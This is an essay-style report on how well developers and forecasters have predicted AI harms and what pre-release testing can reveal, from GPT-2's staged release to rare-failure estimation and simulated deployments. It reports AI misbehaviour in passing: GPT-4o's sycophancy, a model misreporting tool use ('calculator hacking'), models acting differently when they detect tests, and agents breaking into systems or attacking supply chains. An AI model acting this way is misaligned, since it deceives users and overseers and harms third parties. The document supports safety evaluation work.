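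Because of these fears, OpenAI held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and code, and published a version less than a tenth of the size. The company called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

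Outsiders disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to generate. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) argued for releasing the model, but agreed that any proper analysis of malicious uses needs people from several disciplines who know the history of related fields.

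OpenAI then published larger versions in steps.

| Month (2019) | Largest version published | What OpenAI did or reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters | Listed the feared misuses and withheld everything larger |
| May | 345 million | Gave partners in AI and security the two larger versions; judged that many others could already train a model like the one it was publishing |
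| August | 774 million | Had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

Between the stages of GPT-2's release, outside researchers tested some of the feared harms. In August OpenAI cited work at Cornell University in which 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. By November the Cornell researchers had also compared versions of the model. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, and that of the 774-million-parameter version 6.72. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda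 for four extreme ideologies, which showed that extremists could do the same.

These experiments showed what people could do with GPT-2, but OpenAI knew much less about how people were using it. In November it said that it had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing but no instances of misuse, and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

Misuse of this sort would also have been hard to detect. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text. Suppose that it also flagged 5 per cent of human writing, and that GPT-2 had written 1 per cent of a million posts. The detector would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 written by people, so about five in six of the flagged posts would be human writing. OpenAI's report is therefore decent evidence that nobody was posting GPT-2's text in huge volumes,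 but weaker evidence that nobody was using it less conspicuously.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, revisited it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that all the listed misuses had happened, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later. The harms he and his colleagues had seen as imminent and significant turned out to be further away and, in his view, less significant, at least so far. They had also missed what he considered probably the most disruptive use of language models, producing low-grade text to make money online. The people doing this generally meant no harm and were responding to the ordinary incentives of internet publishing.

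Clark attributes the error in timing to the kind of misuser he and his colleagues had in mind. They had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, but few organisations had OpenAI's skills and money. Misuse became common only when very simple interfaces such as ChatGPT made it possible for people with neither. Falling training costs also mattered. By his rough estimate, training GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. To get the timing right, OpenAI would therefore have had to predict prices and product design as well as its models' abilities.

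Clark's verdict carries some weight because it contradicts his own earlier judgment, but it is one insider's impression, and he gives no figures for the amount of misuse. His view that the effects were modest dates from June 2024 and could since have proved as wrong as his original one. The announcement gave no dates or probabilities, so it could not strictly be wrong about timing. We know that its authors held mistaken beliefs about timing only because Clark has said so. He also regrets that they did too few experiments. For example, they had tested whether readers found synthetic news convincing, but had nothing to support the claim about impersonation.

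### What developers expect and what the news records

Model cards offer a much larger sample of developers' expectations. A model card is a developer's short description of a model, its intended uses and its limitations. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks in all 461,181 cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 with those in two other sources. One was the MIT Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 frameworks, mostly by researchers. The other was the AI Incident Database, which then held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports.

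They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, misuse and similar topics, and found them in 64,116. They then used a language model to extract each risk and sort it into one of seven categories, repeating the sorting three times and keeping answers that came up at least twice. When they checked samples by hand, the model's results matched those of people about 90 per cent of the time for extraction and 84 per cent for sorting.

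In 52,983 cards, developers had left the risk section as the default template, which asks for details. Only 9,668 cards, about 2 per cent of the total, described actual risks. Those cards mentioned risks 37,401 times, counting repeats, and the table compares these mentions with the other sources.

| Category | Developers' mentions (%) | Researchers' risks (%) | Recorded incidents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
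| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81 | 40 | 51 |
| Malicious use | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2 | 18 | 4 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1 | 7 | 2 |

The first row combines two of the seven categories, and the researchers' 40 per cent is what remains after subtracting the other rows. Bias and toxic content made up over 44 per cent of developers' mentions but 27 per cent of incidents. Technical failures made up 37 per cent of mentions and 24 per cent of incidents. Developers wrote about what they could see while building and testing a model. They seldom wrote about malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15 per cent of incidents. Sorting errors could explain a gap of a few points, such as the one for misinformation,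 but not one as large as 4 per cent versus 22 per cent.

OpenAI's 2019 list looks good by comparison because it consisted almost entirely of malicious use and misinformation. Together, these make up 35 per cent of recorded incidents, but only 14 per cent of developers' mentions and 23 per cent of the risks researchers listed. The comparison is rough because the database also includes faked videos and other harms unrelated to language models.

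Still, the percentages measure attention rather than prediction. A developer who mentions bias, errors and fraud once each isn't claiming that they will be equally common. Some omissions are reasonable, since a small model that sorts product reviews is of little use to a fraudster. Many of the incidents were probably already in the news when developers wrote their cards, so the comparison barely tests forecasting. It is therefore harder to excuse developers who didn't mention fraud when their models could help fraudsters, because they could have learned about the risk from news reports.

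Rao and colleagues point out that socioeconomic and environmental harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace, so the news is less likely to report them. The figures of 18 and 4 per cent therefore don't show that researchers exaggerate these harms. Journalists can report a faked video of a politician the day it appears, but they may have no event to report, and no single system to blame, if thousands of employers each make a job slightly worse. An incident database also records a harm only if somebody notices that AI was involved, which is difficult with fraudulent text. Finally, a count of incidents doesn't measure their size, so a fault that injures one person can count the same as one that affects a million.

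Model cards are a similarly weak record of what developers know. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on top of existing models, surveyed another 86 practitioners, and compared their concerns with 874 incidents. When asked, these developers showed good general awareness of possible failures, including misuse, but they often did too little about them, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. So a developer who leaves the risk section blank may have foreseen the harm without writing it down, or may have assumed that somebody else would deal with it.

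NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had earlier tried to get researchers to write such things down. In 2020 it required every author to include a statement of their work's broader impact on society, both good and bad. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), reviewers could flag papers that raised ethical concerns, and the organisers passed 13 technically strong ones to a pool of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

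Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, looked at whether authors in a sample of 300 statements described consequences as good or bad, how specific and certain they were, and which areas they discussed, such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) extended the work to all 1,898 statements and published them as a dataset. Both studies appeared within about a year of the conference, too early to compare the statements with what the research led to. But the statements have dates and authors, so someone could now score them, at least on whether they predicted the right kind of harm.

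### Forecasts with numbers

Forecasting studies are easier to score because participants give numbers and dates. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that chance would change if AI systems gained certain abilities, or if companies and governments took certain precautions.

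In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year. That rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect this before 2030, but the paper reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

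Nobody can yet score their estimates of the epidemic itself, and waiting until the end of 2028 will hardly help. If no epidemic occurs, an estimate of 0.3 per cent will have given that outcome a probability of 99.7 per cent, and an estimate of 1.5 per cent will have given it 98.5 per cent. That result would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.01 (0.997 ÷ 0.985). If the annual risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favour the lower estimate by ten to one. An epidemic would favour the higher estimate by five to one.

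Experts have underestimated AI's progress on other tests as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) describes a survey about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, an error it had also found in earlier forecasts about three other benchmarks, including a test of mathematics.

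This pattern is strong, but it has exceptions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a contest in which 413 people forecast what would happen in 2025. AI improved faster than the combined forecast on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. However, some of the contest's best forecasters expected more progress than there was on tests of software engineering and AI research. Public interest in AI also grew more slowly than the combined forecast, a small sign that society may change at a different speed from the technology.

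Forecasters have overestimated how much AI helps people in practice. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results of a randomised trial that tested whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of novices to finish three core tasks with the internet alone, and 27 per cent with AI as well. In the trial, 6.6 per cent succeeded without AI and 5.2 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

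The virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent, and the superforecasters did best, with 8 and 16 per cent. Forecasting skill may therefore be more useful than subject knowledge, although the groups were small and this was a single trial. People who find laboratory work easy may also forget how hard it is for beginners, much as OpenAI's staff in 2019 imagined that misusers would be as skilled as they were.

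Participants barely changed their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 when they learned the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Such a small change may be sensible, since the trial concerned models from mid-2025 and outbreaks depend on much besides the skills of novices.

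In the earlier of the two biological surveys, experts said that the risk of an outbreak would rise to 1.5 per cent once AI could match the virologists. By the time of the later survey a model had done so, yet a different group put the risk of a similar outbreak at only 0.3 per cent. The surveys asked different people differently worded questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a dangerous ability may seem more alarming as a hypothesis than it does once it exists. If so, forecasts of the form "if AI can do this, the risk will be that" should be interpreted cautiously.

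People who agree on a test score can also disagree about what it means. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on AI systems that automate AI research, partly because experts interpret existing measurements so differently. Some think such systems would transform the economy, and others doubt it. Some forecasts will also stay untested for years, such as the predictions of AI's effect on human society by 2040 that panellists updated in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

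### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning that would have come true if everyone had ignored it may instead lead people to take precautions that prevent the harm. Such a prediction is called self-defeating, and ordinary scoring unfairly counts it as wrong.

Suppose a forecaster tells a developer that a harm has a 60 per cent chance of following a release without safeguards, and a 10 per cent chance with them. The developer adds the safeguards before release, and the harm does not occur. The 10 per cent forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.01, but the 60 per cent forecast can't be scored, because there was no release without safeguards. Anyone who remembers only the 60 per cent forecast would wrongly give it a bad score of 0.36.

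Williams and colleagues avoided this confusion in their biological risk study by asking experts to estimate the risk both with and without new safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. If governments and companies took those steps, the absence of a major epidemic in 2028 would not show that the 1.25 per cent estimate had been too high.

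Forecasters can abuse this argument, since anybody whose prediction fails can claim that the warning worked. The claim is credible only with some evidence that the precautions made a difference, and for GPT-2 there is little such evidence. OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months, which could have delayed some misuse. But anyone could download it after November 2019, and by Clark's account the misuses on the list still came later, mostly with better systems. Withholding the model cannot explain why so little happened after its release. OpenAI's publicity might have made readers and websites more careful, but it also drew attention to the technology, and Clark suspects that it encouraged other groups to build copies.

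A developer can make its warnings easier to check by writing down beforehand which precautions it expects to work and how well. It can also predict events that come before harm, such as attempts at misuse. If criminals repeatedly try to misuse a service and its safeguards stop them, the developer's prediction of the threat was right even though nobody was hurt. A developer might also compare what people do with open-weight models to what they attempt on a protected service, although the comparison would be imperfect because different people choose each kind of model.

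### Kind, timing, size and victims

Of the four, people have predicted the kind of harm best. All the misuses on OpenAI's 2019 list eventually happened, and news outlets have reported incidents in every category that Rao and colleagues used. These predictions deserve only moderate credit, because a broad description with no deadline is very hard to prove wrong, and anyone who lists enough kinds of harm will name most of those that occur. Even so, OpenAI missed the large volume of low-grade commercial text, and most developers with model cards left out fraud. The successes show that a careful developer can usually draw up a good list of harms, but not that it can tell which of them will matter most.

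Predictions of timing have been poor, with errors in both directions. AI models reached certain results on several tests years before experts expected. OpenAI's prediction of large-scale misuse of its model was too early, as were forecasters' predictions of when AI would help novices in a laboratory. As a rough rule, a developer could expect an ability sooner than experts say, and widespread misuse only once the tools are cheap and easy to use. This rule rests on a handful of cases, and it may be weaker for agents, because an AI system that can carry out a break-in by itself, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, doesn't need a user with the skill and patience to do it.

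Nobody has properly tested predictions of how large the harms would be. Clark thinks OpenAI overestimated the effects of GPT-2, but he gives no measurements, and counting incidents can't measure those effects. Predictions about rare catastrophes are even harder to test, because there may never be enough cases to show whose estimate was closest.

Developers and forecasters have given the least attention to who would be harmed. OpenAI said in its announcement that the public would need to become more sceptical of what it read online, but said little about who would lose money or reputation. The forecasting studies covered the number of deaths but not who would die. Developers are better at predicting whom bias will harm, because they can compare how a model treats different groups before releasing it. About 8 per cent of the risks in the model cards concerned unequal performance across groups.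 Developers have no comparable test for who will be defrauded, because fraudsters choose their victims.

The timing of a harm is much harder to predict than its kind, so a quiet period after a release is weak evidence that a warning was wrong. Removing phishing from OpenAI's list in November 2019, after nine months without strong evidence of misuse, would have been a mistake.

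## What tests before release can and cannot reveal

A developer can test a model before release instead of relying on forecasts. But a test measures what the model does, or what people do with it under controlled conditions, and more has to happen before anyone is hurt. For misuse to cause harm, the model must be able to do something dangerous, and a person must be able to do more with it than without it. Someone with that ability must then try to cause harm, the defences of the developer and the victim must fail, and the attack must do real damage.

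The extra harm from a release depends on all these links. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people have access to a model and 100 of them (1 in 10,000) try to break into a company. The model raises the share of those 100 who have the necessary skill from 5 to 15 per cent, which equips ten more people. Defences stop five of the ten, and four of the other five do serious damage, so the release adds four damaging break-ins. If 1 in 1,000 people tried, it would add 40, but the model's test results would be the same. The calculation also leaves out anyone who tries only because the model exists.

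A model can also misbehave when nobody is misusing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. In such cases the risk depends on how often the model misbehaves, whether defences stop it and what damage it does, not on who would try to cause harm.

| Kind of test | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and exercises | Whether the model can do it | Whether a beginner could act on the answers |
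| Retraining the model towards misuse | Whether the model could do it without its safeguards | What attackers with better methods could achieve later |
| Randomised trial with people | Whether a person can do more with the model | Whether anyone would try |
| Attempts to get round the safeguards | Whether the developer's defences fail | New methods of attack, and the victims' defences |
| Replaying past conversations with the new model | How often the model misbehaves in ordinary use | Very rare failures and new uses |
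| Limited access for real users | A little of what people attempt and what gets past the safeguards | What a larger and less carefully chosen group would do |

None of these tests measures harm directly, and only limited access provides any evidence about who will try to cause it.

### Testing an open-weight model at its worst

Developers of open-weight models have often reported how frequently a model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the published version. A determined attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing or to become better at dangerous tasks. The team worked at OpenAI, which was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b. To imitate such an attacker, they trained one version of the model to comply with unsafe requests, then trained it further to make it as capable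 as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They did not publish these versions.

The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They compared their retrained models with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of capability in both fields. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

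The retrained models did worse than o3 overall on OpenAI's own tests, and about as well on average in tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that was freely available, but would not advance it significantly. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that even the retrained model did not reach "High". Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

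The design suits open weights because it tests the model that an attacker could make, and OpenAI used its best training methods, which few attackers could have matched in 2025. The study also compared gpt-oss with other open models without retraining them, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overstated what gpt-oss would add.

But a developer cannot recall published weights, so its estimate of the worst case has to hold for as long as anyone uses them. Training methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so an attacker in 2028 might achieve with a small budget what OpenAI could not achieve in 2025. The study is therefore better evidence about the first year or two after release than about later years. It also relied almost entirely on benchmark scores, which may not show how much the model would help a real person.

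### Whether beginners can use what a model knows

Active Site, a non-profit, tested this in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025, in the trial whose result most forecasters got wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The participants worked alone for up to eight weeks on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus. The organisers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

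Only four people succeeded on the three core tasks with AI (5.2 per cent), and five without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI being either useless or a considerable help. The organisers had planned the trial expecting about 19 per cent to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculated that, at the much lower rate they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

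Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggested that AI made a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They devised this analysis after the trial, when they knew that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. But other results also suggest a modest benefit. People with AI generally got further through the steps of each task, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing human cells, against 55 per cent of those without it. Active Site, which organised the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results give it some confidence that there was no large effect.

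The same models did very well on written tests of biology. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests use questions written by experts, while beginners may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. On one task the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, and participants with AI were no more likely than those without it to request the right ones. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. On the one task where the researchers checked, participants who used the models more did no better.

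A developer could easily draw too strong a conclusion from the trial. It tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Users are also getting better at getting help from AI. On the other hand, the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which someone attempting real misuse would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

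Parry and colleagues, who had collected forecasts of the trial's result, also asked forecasters about possible future trials. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7 per cent of beginners with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. When asked to suppose that a repeat found that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, forecasters raised their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. They evidently thought that a fivefold increase in beginners' success would only about double the risk. This makes sense if many outbreaks would come from laboratory accidents or from people who already have the skills, and if most beginners would never try.

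The trial could not test that last assumption, because the organisers paid every participant by the hour to try. A benchmark cannot test it either, because the tester sets the task. To estimate how many people will attempt a crime, a developer needs other evidence, such as police records or misuse of its earlier models.

### Rare failures at a large scale

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can test the safeguards with thousands of requests before release. The public will make billions, so a failure too rare to show up in the tests may happen often after release.

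Suppose that a model has a 1 in 10 million chance of giving a dangerous answer to any one query. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer in 100,000 test queries is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent. Over a billion queries from the public, the model can be expected to give about 100 dangerous answers. A developer could therefore test the model carefully, find nothing, and still face the failure twice a week for a year.

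The developer has to infer the true failure rate from the tests. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 100,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^100,000. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 100,000. So after 100,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below 3 in 100,000. A rate just under that limit would produce nearly 30,000 failures in a billion uses. The developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure to be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10 million.

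Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the test queries resemble the public's and the testers recognise every failure. The problem gets worse as people give models longer and more independent work. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a scenario in which more than a billion people run agents continuously, so that even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

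### Extrapolating from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each test. A model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that it refuses 999 times out of 1,000 will usually look safe if a tester tries it once. Measuring the query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a bad answer, shows that it is more dangerous than a query that fails only once in a million attempts. The test set then provides information about risk even if the model never actually fails.

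Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues estimate how extreme they will be. They first measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores and look at how quickly queries become rarer as the score increases. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they fit the straight line

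log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because high scores are rare. Among n queries, the highest score should be roughly the one that only 1 query in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a,

and reversing the conversion gives the forecast probability for the worst query, exp(−exp(−ψₙ)). The straight line is an assumption, but there is a mathematical reason for it. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and in the one that Jones and colleagues expect here, called the Gumbel distribution, the line is approximately straight.

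This means that the logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the table's invented example, the factor is two.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one gets a bad answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

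A developer that looked only at the answers to the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. With the forecast, it would learn that the next 100,000 queries will probably include at least one that has about a one-in-ten chance of getting a bad answer each time it is asked.

The method can also estimate the chance of at least one bad answer when each query is asked once. That chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i gets a bad answer. It can be high even if no single query is very likely to get one.

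To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used some as a test set and others to stand in for the public's queries. Their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 72 per cent of the time over a wider range of test sizes and models. Their method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores.

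However, some forecasts were badly wrong. The average error over the wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If 72 per cent of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by an average of at least three and a half orders of magnitude. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors look small in absolute terms, but a tiny probability matters when the public makes billions of queries.

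The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and differ only in number. But real attackers adapt to the model and share what works, so a forecast made from last month's attacks may be of little use for a technique that someone invents next month. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that a forecast may also be inaccurate if the public sends a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. They expect the pattern to continue into the billions of queries, but they lacked the resources to check.

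Researchers can also make failures more common on purpose. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes creating an unsafe version of the model, collecting its harmful answers, and correcting for how much more often it gives them than the original does. If the unsafe version gives a particular answer 100 times as often, each occurrence counts as a hundredth. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5 per cent chance of containing one such failure. The estimate may be far too low, however, if the unsafe version seldom fails in one of the ways the original does. Parulekar and Liu (2026) find in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that existing methods remain fragile for the rarest events and sometimes return an estimate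 of zero.

### Forecasts checked after release

Jones and colleagues could only imitate a release, but Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts with how OpenAI's models behaved after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it had used. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the two rates.

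The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They made their forecasts for the first three releases in retrospect. For the last, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they had updated the method after the model's release, so these were not strictly forecasts made before launch either.

Replaying conversations predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common much better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that have caused trouble before. Among the kinds of prohibited content that both methods covered, and whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time and the usual tests 54 per cent, barely better than chance. This is unsurprising, because prompts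 chosen for their difficulty show how a model handles hard cases but are little help in estimating how often ordinary users will present them.

The new method, which replayed conversations, did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. Rates for many kinds of misbehaviour had barely changed, so that assumption was often nearly right. The new method gave the better estimate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially. Developers most need forecasts of such changes, although 11 is a small number.

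The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. OpenAI already knew about this behaviour from an earlier model, so it had foreseen the kind of problem but underestimated its frequency. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test system and the real one. They calculate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

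They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more, and found none. This limit, the same as in the earlier calculation, still allows for many failures in a billion uses. They say that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million, since the chance of seeing it would be about 10 per cent. OpenAI recommends its traditional tests for severe but very rare risks, and replayed conversations for the range of problems likely in ordinary use.

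Replayed conversations are also harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests are, which matters because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9 per cent of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

Outsiders cannot repeat most of this work because only OpenAI has the conversations, so the team also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. An independent evaluator could therefore roughly forecast how often a chatbot will misbehave, but not how much harm will result, because neither version of the method grades what users do after they receive a reply.

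### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's tests had not prevented this.

OpenAI had run its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It had also given the update to a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it. Experienced staff had spent time talking to the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's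 impressions, even though the test results were favourable. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The measurements were weaker evidence than they looked. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests was designed to detect sycophancy. The trial with users measured whether they liked the model, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it thinks this probably made the problem worse. Training and the trial therefore both relied on users' approval, so a model that had learned to win it by flattery would naturally do well in the trial.

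The harm was foreseeable, and OpenAI had partly foreseen it. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, and some of its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI could have anticipated the harm without predicting what any user would do, by asking why the testers were uneasy and checking the model for sycophancy.

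Some tester will have a bad feeling about almost any model, so a developer can't abandon a release every time that happens. But OpenAI could have investigated the testers' comments further. A few days spent comparing the old and new models' replies to people who were angry, distressed or mistaken would probably have revealed the change. This would have only briefly delayed an update that OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle.

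OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. It adjusted the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day, but it could not undo the conversations people had already had. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems even when the measurements look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. The tests will help with future sycophancy, and taking testers' impressions more seriously might help with problems that nobody has thought to measure.

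### Agents and limited use

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because their behaviour depends on how other software responds to them. Connecting an unreleased agent to real systems may cause the harm testers are trying to predict, but an agent cut off from those systems may behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried using a second model to imitate the software's responses to coding agents. Another model could usually tell the simulated sessions from real ones, but not when the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past responses and read-only versions of network services.

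A model can also look more or less safe depending on the simulation used to test it. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's report on Astra's safety says that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Both findings may be right, since a model can improve in most situations and get worse in a particular one. A developer that knew only one of these results would have misjudged the risk.

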